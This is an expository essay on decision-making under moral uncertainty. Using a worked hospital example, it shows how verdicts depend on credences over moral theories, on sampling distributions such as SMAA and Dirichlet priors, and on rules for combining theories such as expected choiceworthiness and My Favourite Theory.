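# How Moral Verdicts Depend on the Prior over Moral Theories, and What Justifies Random Priors over Values or Goals

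## Moral theories, credences and the distribution behind a verdict

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the nets do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and learning more about malaria would not resolve this uncertainty.

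A person in Alice's position can still reason about what to do. She can list the moral theories she takes seriously, judge how probable each one is, and look for the option that does best when she combines them. That option is the verdict. It may depend on the probabilities, and sometimes a small change in them reverses it, so it matters where they come from. MacAskill and colleagues largely leave that open. They argue that most people should be less sure of their moral views than they are, then discuss how one should act given whatever probabilities one has.

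Someone with no good reason to choose any particular set of probabilities may use a random prior, which either spreads probability evenly or assigns the probabilities at random. People who model or build agents with several goals do much the same when they don't know how much weight to give each goal.

### Scores, credences and their average

In this literature, a moral theory is a view that ranks or scores an agent's options by how right or good they are. The score is called choiceworthiness. It represents the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, so both a theory about keeping promises and a theory about producing welfare can assign it. A credence is the probability the agent gives to a theory being correct. Credences sum to one across the listed theories, assuming that exactly one of them is correct. The prior is the agent's distribution of credence before taking some piece of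 evidence into account.

"The agent's credences" could mean the degrees of confidence she actually has or the ones her evidence and arguments support. MacAskill and colleagues stay neutral between the two. The second reading is the relevant one for asking what justifies a prior, because on the first her credences are just a fact about her state of mind and there is nothing to justify.

Expected choiceworthiness is the average of an option's scores, weighted by credence. For an option A and theories T1, T2 and so on, with C for credence and CW for choiceworthiness:

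EC(A) = C(T1) × CW1(A) + C(T2) × CW2(A) + … = Σ C(Ti) × CWi(A)

The rule that goes with the formula is to choose the option with the highest total.

The main argument for averaging comes from ordinary decisions under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's case of a physician choosing among three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. The first drug relieves the complaint without curing it. One of the other two is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the physician can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, the first drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has an expected value of zero. She should prescribe the first drug, although it is certain not to be the best one. MacAskill and colleagues apply this reasoning to morality. People average over uncertain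 propositions of every kind, in biology as elsewhere, whether contingent or necessary, and it would be odd if moral propositions alone called for a different procedure.

Luca Zanetti, a philosopher of science, points out that risk analysts often treat uncertainty that comes from chance differently from uncertainty that comes from ignorance. But he also gives an example of why averaging appeals to people. Two theories have a credence of one half each. The first scores three options at 100, 80 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 80 and 100. The middle option averages 80 and the other two average 50, so averaging selects an option that neither theory ranks first.

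### A hospital with two programmes

A hospital has money for one of two programmes. Programme A helps more patients. Programme B keeps a promise the hospital made and serves the worst off. The board knows what each programme would achieve and is unsure only about which of three moral theories is correct: a welfare theory (T1), on which total benefit counts; a promise theory (T2), on which keeping one's word weighs heavily; and a priority theory (T3), on which benefits to the worst off count for more. The scores are invented for illustration.

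| | Programme A | Programme B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory (T1) | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Promise theory (T2) | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Priority theory (T3) | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Average with equal credences | 5 | 4⅔ | +⅓ |

With a credence of one third in each theory, A wins by a third of a point because its lead on the welfare theory is larger than B's leads on the other two combined. Those two theories together hold two thirds of the credence, so a board that asked only which programme was more likely to be right would choose B. The formula trades off the probability of being wrong against how wrong one would be. Other rules for combining theories make that trade-off differently or not at all.

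A small change in the credences can also reverse the result. The lead of A over B is 6 × C(T1) − 2 × C(T2) − 3 × C(T3). Suppose the board lowers its credence in the welfare theory from a third to a quarter and divides the rest equally between the other two. The lead becomes 1.5 − 0.75 − 1.125, or −0.375, and the hospital should now run B. The board is unlikely to be sure enough of its credence in the welfare theory to rule out a quarter.

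### What the averaging takes for granted

The formula needs scores that are comparable across theories. Many theories, if they yield numbers at all, yield them on an interval scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. Only the ratios between differences in score are meaningful, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the theory unchanged. Adding a constant doesn't affect the formula's verdict, because it changes every option's score equally, but multiplying can. For example, halving the welfare theory's scores, to 4 for A and 1 for B, gives the same theory. But the three differences between A and B become +3, −2 and −3, and with equal credences B now wins by two thirds of a point.

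To use the formula, the board must be able to compare a point on one theory with a point on another. MacAskill and colleagues call this unit-comparability, and they recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness only where it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with someone who is evenly split between classical utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing, and who can save five people by killing one. The formula gives an answer only if a net four deaths matter more, or less, on the first theory than one forbidden killing does on the second. It is hard to see what could settle that, especially since at least one of the theories is false. Some theories may not supply numbers at all. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the categorical imperative and those that violate it, and provides no measure of how many lies add up to a murder.

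Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that expected choice-worthiness is undefined even on very minimal definitions of a moral theory. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes the problem to the source of the scores. He proposes asking how much one would desire an option on the supposition that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. That would put all the scores on one person's scale of desire, but it would also make them partly facts about that person. A planning system described in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks the theories so that a higher theory's concerns always come first, which avoids the need for a common unit between theories of different rank. The system still needs another mechanism to decide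 between theories of the same rank.

The formula also works only if credences in moral claims make sense. If moral judgements express attitudes such as approval rather than beliefs, as non-cognitivists hold, it is unclear what such a credence would be a credence in. MacAskill and colleagues instead treat the existence of moral uncertainty as a problem for non-cognitivists. It also need not matter that basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. Truths of arithmetic could not have been otherwise either, yet people are reasonably unsure whether some large number is prime.

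Elizabeth Harman (2015) holds in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that what a person ought to do usually depends on the true morality and her non-moral beliefs, not on her moral credences. If moral credences settled what a person ought to do, she argues, someone certain of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. But a Mafia member who sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people is plainly to blame. The usual reply is that people cannot easily find out the true morality and have to decide anyway, and that a person who does what she believes is right deserves some credit. Harman can grant that the true morality is hard to find out, so the dispute is over whether that difficulty excuses people who act on false moral views, which she denies.

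### Credence and goal weight

Now imagine a different hospital, whose board has no moral doubts at all. It is certain that helping patients, keeping promises and serving the worst off all matter, and it treats them as three goals. It scores each programme on each goal, gives every goal a weight that states how much the goal counts against the others, and adds up:

V(A) = w1 × g1(A) + w2 × g2(A) + w3 × g3(A)

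Here w is the goal weight and g is the score on the goal. If the scores are those in the table and each weight is one third, A again wins by a third of a point, and the arithmetic is the same for both boards.

The first board's numbers are credences, so they should depend on the evidence about which theory is true. If the board came across a decisive argument against the promise theory, its credence in that theory would have to fall to zero and its credences in the other two would have to rise. The second board's numbers are weights that measure importance. That board was never in doubt about which theories are true, so learning more about that need not change its weights.

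A single problem can involve both a weight inside a theory and a credence in that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who is unsure whether only welfare has value or whether one should maximise a weighted sum of welfare and beauty. Suppose the second theory values a unit of beauty at 0.4 units of welfare, the person's credence in it is one half, and a unit of welfare is worth the same on both theories. The expected choiceworthiness of a unit of beauty is then 0.2, so in any choice between known amounts of welfare and beauty, this person will act like someone who is certain that beauty counts for 0.2. But an argument that convinced the uncertain person that beauty has value would double their figure to 0.4, while the certain person's figure would stay the same because they already believed it. Only the uncertain person has a reason to study the question before choosing.

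The other difference lies in the units. Suppose a point on the second board's patient goal stands for a hundred patients, so that A helps 800 people and B helps 200. If a clerk counts in tens instead, the scores become 80 and 20, and with the weights still at one third each, A's lead grows from a third of a point to more than eighteen points. To keep the board's trade-offs, the weight on patients must shrink tenfold relative to the others, which after rescaling gives weights of 1/21, 10/21 and 10/21. These unequal weights express the same priorities as the equal weights did in the original units. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral starting point until someone has fixed the units, and there is often more than one sensible way to do that.

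A credence of one third in the welfare theory stays one third whatever unit its scores are in. The unit still affects the verdict, as halving the scores showed, but it does so separately, by setting the exchange rate between theories. A goal weight combines the goal's importance and the choice of unit in a single number, so an even spread is harder to defend for goals than for theories. One can at least argue that the evidence favours none of the theories, whereas an even spread over goals may reflect only the clerk's habits.

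Writers on machine ethics often fail to distinguish credences from goal weights. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat credences as the shares of a population that endorse each theory, and add in a note that they may also express one individual's confidence. But a population can split evenly between two theories without anyone in it being in doubt. The shares determine how much influence each group has, which makes them closer to goal weights. Szabo and Modgil also adjust the credences to circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot must choose between saving an unconscious patient and saving scarce insulin that many others may need. Because the robot has too little time and computing power to predict the consequences of saving the insulin, they cut the credence in utilitarianism for that option. The caution is sensible, but the robot's poor predictions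 are a reason to distrust the scores it computes under utilitarianism, not evidence that the theory is false. The same number is thus used for an individual's confidence, a group's influence and the reliability of the robot's predictions, and a justification that suits one of these uses may not suit the others.

### Two meanings of "random prior"

The phrase "random prior" also has two meanings. It can mean an even spread, where the board gives each of the three theories a credence of one third. Nothing is drawn at random, so programme A always wins by a third of a point. It can also mean that someone draws the weights by lot. A first draw might give the three theories 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A would win by 1.8 points. The next might give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and B would win by 0.7. If the lottery treats the theories alike, each theory's weight will average one third in the long run, and A's average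 lead will settle at a third of a point. But a hospital that acts on a single draw could end up with either programme. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the lottery is often an even spread too, with every possible list of weights equally likely.

An even spread of credence and a random draw need different defences. Anyone who spreads credence evenly claims that the evidence favours no theory over another, and must defend both that claim and the choice of theories included. Anyone who draws at random must justify the procedure, and the justification depends on its use. An analyst may draw ten thousand lists of weights to find out how fragile a verdict is without believing any of them. A theorist who knows nothing about an agent's goals may draw goals at random to see what such agents tend to do. Acting on the draw is harder to defend. MacAskill and colleagues consider a person who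 thinks several theories are tied for most probable and picks one of them at random to follow; they object that this seems arbitrary. Drawing a whole list of weights is less extreme, because every theory still gets some weight. But if the hospital draws the second list and runs programme B, the only reason it can give the patients whom A would have helped is the result of the draw.

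## How to measure how often a verdict changes with the distribution

Lowering one credence from a third to a quarter moved the hospital's money from programme A to programme B. That one comparison doesn't show how common reversals are, or how close the board's own credences are to the nearest reversal. To find out, the board can start by mapping all the credences it could hold.

Three credences that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle. At each corner one theory has all the credence, along the opposite side it has none, and at the centre all three have equal credence. The triangle is the three-theory case of the weight simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative weights that sum to one. With four theories the simplex is a tetrahedron, and with more it has too many dimensions to draw. The scores and the rule for combining them determine a verdict or a tie at every point, so we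 can measure the share of the triangle in which each programme wins.

### Where each programme wins

Write c1, c2 and c3 for the credences in the welfare, promise and priority theories. A's lead over B is 6c1 − 2c2 − 3c3. The credences sum to one, so 1 − c1 − c3 can stand in for c2, and the lead becomes

8c1 − 2 − c3

A wins when this is positive, that is, when c1 is above (2 + c3)/8. This threshold rises with credence in the priority theory, so A then needs more credence in the welfare theory to win, because B's lead is larger on the priority theory than on the promise theory.

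If the priority theory has no credence, A wins only if c1 is above 1/4. If it has all the credence not given to the welfare theory, then c3 equals 1 − c1, the lead is 9c1 − 3, and A wins only if c1 is above 1/3. These thresholds are break-even credences, the credences in a theory at which the verdict changes. However the board divides the remaining credence, A wins when the welfare theory has more than a third and B wins when it has less than a quarter. Between these thresholds, the verdict depends on the division. For example, when the welfare theory has a credence of 0.3, A wins if the priority theory's credence is below 0.4.

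A simple formula gives the same figures more quickly. If A is ahead by a points on one theory and behind by b points on average across the others, it breaks even when the credence in the theory that favours it is b/(a + b). That is 2/8 when the promise theory has the rest of the credence, 3/9 when the priority theory has it, and 2.5/8.5, or about 0.29, when the two share it equally. A board that starts from equal credences and keeps the other two theories level can therefore lower its credence in the theory that favours A by about four percentage points before the verdict changes.

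A break-even credence is useful because the board can calculate it before deciding how confident it is in the welfare theory. The board then only has to judge whether its confidence is above or below that figure, which is easier than defending an exact number.

The boundary between the two programmes is a straight line across the triangle, from the point (1/4, 3/4, 0) on one side to the point (1/3, 0, 2/3) on another. A wins on the welfare theory's side of the line, and B wins on the other. With more options there are more lines, but each option that wins anywhere wins in a single region without holes. If A wins at two different lists of credences, then at any mixture of those lists its lead over each rival is the same mixture of its two leads, which is still positive, so A wins there too.

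### Counting wins

Nobody can draw a readable diagram for ten options and thirty theories. Operations researchers had the same problem with goal weights and developed a method that samples weights from the simplex. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced it in *SMAA* as stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, which later writers call stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. They designed it for groups whose members need not state their preferences. The analyst works backwards from each option to the weights that would make it the best one.

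The method also works for credences because the arithmetic is the same. Lahiri, writing on group decisions, notes that one can treat possible states of the world as criteria and their probabilities as weights, although he prefers to read weights as probabilities. Weights and credences still mean different things, as in the example of the hospital's two boards.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a distribution over the simplex and draw a list of weights from it. If the scores are uncertain as well, draw a set of scores.
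2. Work out each option's weighted total and rank the options.
3. Add one to the winner's count, and add the drawn list to a running total kept for that winner.
4. Repeat many thousands of times. Then divide each count by the number of draws, and each running total by the winner's count.

An option's divided count is its acceptability index, the share of sampled weight lists under which it comes first. Its divided running total is its central weight vector, the average of the lists under which it comes first. Lahdelma and colleagues take this vector to represent the typical valuation behind choosing that option.

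The third measure, the confidence factor, is the probability that an option comes first when the weights are fixed at that option's central weight vector and only the scores vary (van Valkenhoef 2024, in the software manual *Stochastic Multi-Criteria Acceptability Analysis*). A low confidence factor means that the analyst would need better data on what the options achieve even if the weights were settled.

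In the hospital example, these measures can be calculated exactly if every list of credences is equally likely. Both programmes have an acceptability index of one half. A's central weight vector is about 0.53 for the welfare theory, 0.25 for the promise theory and 0.22 for the priority theory. B's is about 0.14, 0.42 and 0.44, in the same order. A board member who supports A can see from its vector roughly what she would have to believe, without anyone asking for her credences. Both confidence factors are 1 because the example treats the scores as known.

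Now suppose delays have a one-in-five chance of cutting A's score on the welfare theory from 8 to 4. A's acceptability index falls to 0.44, and its central weight vector moves slightly further towards the welfare theory. Under those weights A still wins if it scores 8 but narrowly loses if it scores 4, so its confidence factor is 0.8.

An index that counts only first places can undervalue compromises. Suppose the hospital could also split the money and get scores exactly halfway between those of A and B. For every list of credences, the split programme's total would lie halfway between the other two, so its acceptability index would be zero even though it is never the worst option. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the method to count every rank because the original version could favour extreme options that lacked majority support. Under the extended method, the split programme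 has an index of zero for first place and one for second.

### Drawing the weights

One way to draw evenly from the simplex is to draw an independent exponential random number for each theory and divide each number by the sum of them all. An exponential random number is a positive number that exceeds x with probability e^−x, and a computer can produce one by taking minus the natural logarithm of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This method works because the joint density of the exponential numbers depends only on their sum, so once the sum is fixed, every way of dividing it among the theories is equally likely.

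Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, gets the same result with a different method. For three weights, he draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and uses the lengths of the three segments they divide the interval into as the weights.

Drawing three uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum produces lists that cluster towards the middle of the triangle, and A's index comes out at 7/12 instead of 1/2. An analyst who did this would have changed the distribution without noticing.

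The exponential recipe also yields A's index without any simulation. Call the three exponential numbers E1, E2 and E3. Dividing them all by their sum can't change which programme is ahead, so A wins when 6E1 is greater than 2E2 + 3E3, or equivalently when

E1 > E2/3 + E3/2

Exponential numbers have no memory: given that E1 has already passed some value, the chance that it goes on for a further distance x is still e^−x. So the chance that E1 exceeds the whole right-hand side is the chance that it exceeds E2/3 multiplied by the chance that it exceeds E3/2. The first chance is 3/4, or 6/8, and the second is 2/3, or 6/9. Therefore

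A's index = 6/8 × 6/9 = 1/2

The map gives the same answer. A's region is a smaller triangle that shares the welfare theory's corner. It takes up three quarters of one side that meets at that corner and two thirds of the other. Each fraction is one minus a break-even credence. The region's share of the whole triangle's area is the product of the two fractions, which is one half.

The short product works here because only one theory favours A. When several do, the region is more complicated, but exact formulas still exist for comparing two options. *Volume of slices and sections of the simplex in closed form* (2014) derives one for the part of a simplex on one side of a flat cut, and *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (2018) describes another whose number of steps grows only with the square of the dimension. With more than two options, each region has several cuts,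 so simulation is usually simpler.

Simulation also takes little computation. Tervonen calculates that 9,604 draws are enough to estimate an acceptability index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of weights. Estimating an option's central weight vector takes more draws, because only the draws that the option wins count toward the average. By his formula, the same precision would take about 19,000 draws for the hospital and about 480,000 for an option that won 2% of the time.

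### The index depends on the sampling distribution

An index of one half came from treating every list of credences as equally likely. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, point out that index values depend on the assumed distribution. They note that analysts commonly use a uniform distribution when they have no information about preferences, but the sampled weights need not be equally probable.

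The analyst can measure how much this matters by using the Dirichlet distribution, a family of distributions over the simplex. The symmetric form has one parameter, alpha, and its density at a list of weights is proportional to the product of the weights, each raised to the power alpha − 1. When alpha is 1, that product is constant and the distribution is uniform. A smaller alpha moves the draws towards the corners, where one theory has nearly all the credence, and a larger alpha moves them towards the centre, where the credences are nearly equal. To sample from the symmetric form, the analyst replaces the exponential numbers with draws from a gamma distribution with shape parameter alpha.

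| Alpha | Typical draw | A's acceptability index |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | Nearly all credence in one theory | Approaches 1/3 |
| 1 | Any list equally likely | 1/2 |
| 2 | Somewhat nearer the centre | 0.54 |
| 10 | Moderately close to equal credences | About 0.66 |
| 100 | Close to equal credences | About 0.93 |
| Growing without limit | Equal credences | Approaches 1 |

When alpha is close to zero, nearly every draw lands near a corner. The corners are equally likely and A wins at only one of them, so its index approaches a third. When alpha is very large, nearly every draw lands near the centre, where A leads by a third of a point, so A nearly always wins. Its index approaches 1 slowly because this lead is small, and even modest scatter often puts a draw where A loses.

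All these distributions treat the theories symmetrically, giving each an average weight of a third. An analyst could still make A look weak by sampling near the corners, or safe by sampling near the centre, and call the weights random either way. An acceptability index therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the distribution used to compute it.

Tervonen warns that the scale of the scores also matters. If the board again halves the welfare theory's scores, A's lead on that theory falls to 3, and A's index under the uniform distribution falls from 1/2 to 3/5 × 3/6, or 0.3. This change of scale moves the index further than raising alpha from 1 to 10 does.

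The board may also know something about its credences without having exact numbers. Tervonen lists constraints an analyst can impose on the draws, including upper and lower limits, limits on ratios, and a ranking of the weights. In a study of lift systems that he describes, four of the six criteria measured service to passengers, so the analysts required the weights on cost and floor area to be at least 0.1 each to stop passenger service from dominating. A moral view could dominate in the same way if the list of theories contained four versions of it.

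In the hospital case, the board members may agree only that the welfare theory is at least as probable as each of the others. Its credence must then be at least a third, which is enough for A to win unless the welfare theory has exactly a third and the priority theory has two thirds. The agreement rules out that exception, so A wins under every remaining list, and its index is 1 whatever distribution the analyst spreads over those lists.

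### How much error the verdict can absorb

Often the board has a particular distribution in mind, such as equal credences, and wants to know how far off that distribution could be before the verdict changes. Counting wins across the whole simplex doesn't measure this, because the sample may include many lists the board would never consider.

Statisticians who study how sensitive their conclusions are to uncertain inputs, a field that Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, calls robust Bayesian analysis, have a suitable test. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, start with a baseline prior and mix in a share of some other distribution, which they call the contamination:

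mixed prior = (1 − e) × baseline + e × contamination

Here e is how much error in the baseline the analyst considers possible. The analyst fixes e and finds the range of answers as the contamination varies. Berger and Berliner apply this to probabilities updated on data. The hospital has no new data, so it can apply the test directly to A's lead.

With equal credences A leads by 1/3. The contamination that hurts A most puts all its credence in the priority theory, where A trails by 3. A's lead under the mixture is then

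(1 − e) × 1/3 − 3e

which is positive as long as e is below 0.1. If the contaminating share is less than a tenth, A survives whatever the contamination is. At exactly a tenth, the worst mixture has credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the programmes tie. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the board had started from credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A would lead by 1.8 points and could survive any contamination below 0.375.

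Allowing every contamination may be too cautious, since one of them is complete certainty in the priority theory. Berger and Berliner also consider narrower classes, such as contaminations with a single peak. The hospital could exclude any contamination that gives one theory more than half the credence. The worst remaining contamination splits its credence equally between the promise and priority theories, and the limit on e rises only from 0.1 to about 0.12. The choice of class makes little difference in this example because A does badly on both theories.

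Another test looks for the smallest change in the probabilities that would make a different option best. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* (Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs, 1968) gives an algorithm for finding it. For the hospital, the change that reduces A's lead fastest is moving credence from the welfare theory to the priority theory. Each percentage point moved reduces the lead by 0.09 of a point, so a shift of 1/27, or about 3.7 percentage points, produces a tie. This makes the verdict look more fragile than the contamination test did, because the contamination took credence from all the theories in proportion, including the promise theory, and moving credence from the promise theory to the priority theory reduces A's lead much less.

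A reversal just past the tie hardly matters, though, because the two programmes are then almost equally good. *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* therefore modifies the test to find the nearest distribution at which switching would gain some fixed amount. If the board wouldn't regret an error of less than half a point, it could move up to 5/54 of its credence, or about 9 percentage points, from the welfare theory to the priority theory before it would regret keeping A.

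### Why sampling leaves the verdict alone

A board unsure of its credences might put a second distribution over possible credences. If the board maximises expected choiceworthiness and has to act now, only the average of that second distribution affects what it ought to do.

The proof is short. Let the list of credences c vary according to any distribution, and write E for the average over that distribution. For each list, A's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of ci × CWi(A). Averaging over the lists gives

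E[Σ ci × CWi(A)] = Σ E[ci] × CWi(A)

because the scores stay the same from draw to draw and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The right-hand side is A's expected choiceworthiness under the average list. The same holds for every other option, so the board should choose exactly as it would if it were sure of the average credences.

Every symmetric Dirichlet distribution gives each theory an average of one third, so A always wins by a third of a point in expected choiceworthiness. Its acceptability index, however, ranges from just over 1/3 to nearly 1. When alpha is close to zero, B wins about two thirds of the draws, even though A still has the higher expected choiceworthiness. A board that samples thousands of lists and adopts whichever programme wins most often is therefore using a majority vote among the draws instead of expected choiceworthiness, probably without meaning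 to.

In the uniform case, each programme wins half the draws, but A's average winning margin is 2 points and B's is 4/3. A's average lead over all draws is therefore 1/3 of a point (half of 2 minus half of 4/3), which is also its lead at equal credences. An acceptability index measures how often an option wins but not by how much, so an analyst should report the average margins beside it.

The proof assumes that the board learns nothing before it acts. If a study could reveal which list of credences the arguments support, the study's value would depend on the spread of the distribution. Suppose every list is equally likely. After the study, the board would run A half the time, when A leads B by an average of 2 points, and B otherwise. That is worth 1 point more on average than always running B, whereas running A without a study is worth 1/3 of a point more, so the study adds 2/3 of a point.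 It would add about 5/3 of a point if alpha were close to zero, and almost nothing if alpha were very large, because the board would already know the answer.

Acting on a list drawn at random has no such benefit. With the uniform distribution, the hospital would run A half the time. By its own average credences, it would then gain only 1/6 of a point over always running B, which is half the gain from always running A.

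The proof also relies on the averaging formula. The spread of a distribution can change the verdict as well as the index under rules that don't weight theories in proportion to credence.

### What an index supports

An acceptability index of one half does not mean that A has a 50% probability of being the right programme. At equal credences, that probability is one third, because only the welfare theory favours A. The index approaches one third only as alpha approaches zero, because each draw then puts nearly all credence in a single theory. The index also does not show that half of all reasonable people would choose A. That would require evidence that reasonable people's credences are spread evenly over the triangle, which sampling does not provide.

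If we accept these scores, these three theories, the averaging rule and a uniform distribution, A wins under half of the possible credences. Someone who rejects the uniform distribution has no reason to accept that fraction, but can still use the break-even credences, which don't depend on the distribution.

Extreme values of the index support stronger claims, provided the sampling covered the whole simplex. An option whose exact index is zero under the uniform distribution can at most tie for first place, whatever the credences. Analysts work with estimates, though, and Tervonen suggests treating an option as inefficient when its index is near zero, for example below 0.05. That is reasonable for shortening a long list of lift systems but riskier with moral theories, because an option with a tiny index can still be the only acceptable one to somebody who is nearly certain of a single theory.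 A uniform distribution over many theories almost never produces credences that concentrated.

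## How the rule for combining theories alters the sensitivity

Programme A's index of one half came from averaging the scores. With the same scores and the same even spread over lists of credences, other rules for combining the theories can make A win on a third of the lists, a quarter of them or all of them. The rules differ in how much they rely on a theory's probability and how much on its stakes, meaning the differences between the scores it gives the options.

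### Following the most probable theory

Under the simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, the agent does whatever her most probable theory recommends. A wins when the welfare theory has the highest credence of the three. Under an even spread, each theory has the highest credence in a third of the lists, so A's index is 1/3.

The rule's recommendation changes only when a different theory comes to have the highest credence. The board could lower its credence in the welfare theory from 0.9 to 0.4, dividing the rest equally, and A would still get all the money. But a shift from 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 moves all the money to B. When theories tie for the highest credence, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of the rule, let the agent follow any tied theory that she hasn't violated more recently than the others. Without this restriction, as MacAskill and colleagues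 point out, someone split evenly on abortion could sabotage a clinic on Wednesday under one view and punish himself for it on Thursday under the other.

The main objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores stakes. Suppose an agent has a credence of 51% in a theory on which an act is slightly better than its alternative, and 49% in a theory on which the act is gravely wrong. My Favourite Theory recommends the act, which seems reckless. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that weighing the small gain on one theory against the grave wrong on the other requires a common scale, and that there isn't one.

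MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case that needs only rankings of the options. A judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

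Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, even though conviction is the worst option on theories to which she gives a combined 65% credence, and a retrial ranks first or second on every theory. So the rule wastes information even when nobody can compare stakes across theories. Its verdict also depends on how finely she divides her theories.

### Averaging and swamping

Expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account, but very large stakes can then decide the matter almost alone. Suppose A's lead on the welfare theory is N points instead of 6, and the priority theory, on which B leads by 3, has the rest of the credence. A wins when the credence in the welfare theory is above

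3/(N + 3)

This is a third when N is 6, just under 5% when N is 60, and about 0.5% when N is 600. Over the whole triangle, A's index is N/(N + 2) × N/(N + 3), which rises from 0.50 to 0.92 to 0.99 for the same values of N. With N at 600, a board that was 99% sure the welfare theory was false would still have to run A. Philosophers call this swamping, or fanaticism. Makins points out that it comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that is one of the main attractions of averaging.

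Even when one theory has much higher stakes than another, the verdict can still depend on how much credence each gets. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries who fail to give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues roughly estimate the credence in this view above which someone should give, assuming that it takes $3,200 to save a child's life through charity. They think it would still be wrong to keep $3,200 if spending it would spare a child a one-in-ten chance of drowning, but they are much less sure at one in a hundred. The stakes if Singer is right are therefore at least ten times the stakes if he is wrong, and perhaps less than a hundred times. On these figures, someone with a credence of at least 10% in Singer's view should give, and someone below 1% may keep the money. Many people's credences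 probably fall in between, so for them both the credence and the ratio of stakes matter.

In population ethics, swamping can increase with the size of the decision. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, show that as more lives are at stake, averaging pushes an agent towards the options favoured by the total view and its close relatives, even if her credence in them is low. The total view ranks populations by their sum of welfare, while the average view ranks them by welfare per person.

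To see how this works, take n people with a welfare of 10 each, and consider adding m people with a welfare of 1. On the total view this is a gain of m. On the average view it is a loss of 9m/(n + m), which can never reach 9. Let c be the credence in the total view, give the average view the rest, and let a point of total welfare count the same as a point of average welfare. Adding the people wins when

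c × m > (1 − c) × 9m/(n + m)

or equivalently when c/(1 − c) is above 9/(n + m). If the final population is a thousand, a credence of about 0.9% in the total view is enough. If it is a million, about 0.0009% is enough. An agent who is nearly certain of the average view must then act against it.

How the agent divides her credence among the views whose stakes grow with the population still matters. On a critical-level view, adding a life is good only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. Suppose the agent has 1% credence in the total view, where that level is zero, 2% in a critical-level view with a level of 3, and 97% in the average view. In large enough cases she will act as if the level were 2, the credence-weighted average of zero and 3. The average view has almost no influence, but moving one percentage point of credence between the other two changes which lives she should add.

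The result also depends on the exchange rate between the theories. MacAskill and colleagues note that if the total and average views have equal stakes in a world with one person, the total view will decide almost every real question about population, whereas if their stakes are equal in a world of 10^100 people, the average view will. This is compatible with Greaves and Ord's result, because adding enough people makes the total view decisive at any fixed exchange rate. The rate determines whether real populations are large enough for that to happen.

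### Putting theories on one scale

The hospital example has the same problem to a lesser degree. Halving the welfare theory's scores lowered A's index from 0.5 to 0.3, so the choice of scale can matter as much as a substantial change in credence. A natural solution is to find a case where two theories agree and set their units equal there.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the exchange rate between two theories can depend on which pair of lives is used to set it. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but they agree with utilitarians that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and that a utilitarian values a life at its length in years and a prioritarian at the square root of that length. If both women are 16, saving the second is worth 25 − 16 = 9 points to the utilitarian and √25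 − √16 = 1 point to the prioritarian. Treating these values as equal makes one prioritarian point worth nine utilitarian points. If both are 64, the utilitarian value is still 9 but the prioritarian value is only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian point is worth about 16.5 utilitarian points.

MacAskill and colleagues still think that some comparisons between theories are true. In their view, an option has an amount of choiceworthiness much as an object has an amount of mass, so doubling all of a theory's scores produces a different theory. "The welfare theory" would then be a family of theories, one for each multiple of the scores, and choosing a scale would mean dividing credence among them.

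For instance, the board could split its credence in the welfare theory equally between a version with a lead of 6 and a version with a lead of 3. The average lead is then 4.5, and A's index falls to about 0.42. With a third of the credence in each family, B wins by a sixth of a point. The board can't spread its credence evenly over every possible version, because the multiples have no upper limit and no probability distribution is uniform over all of them.

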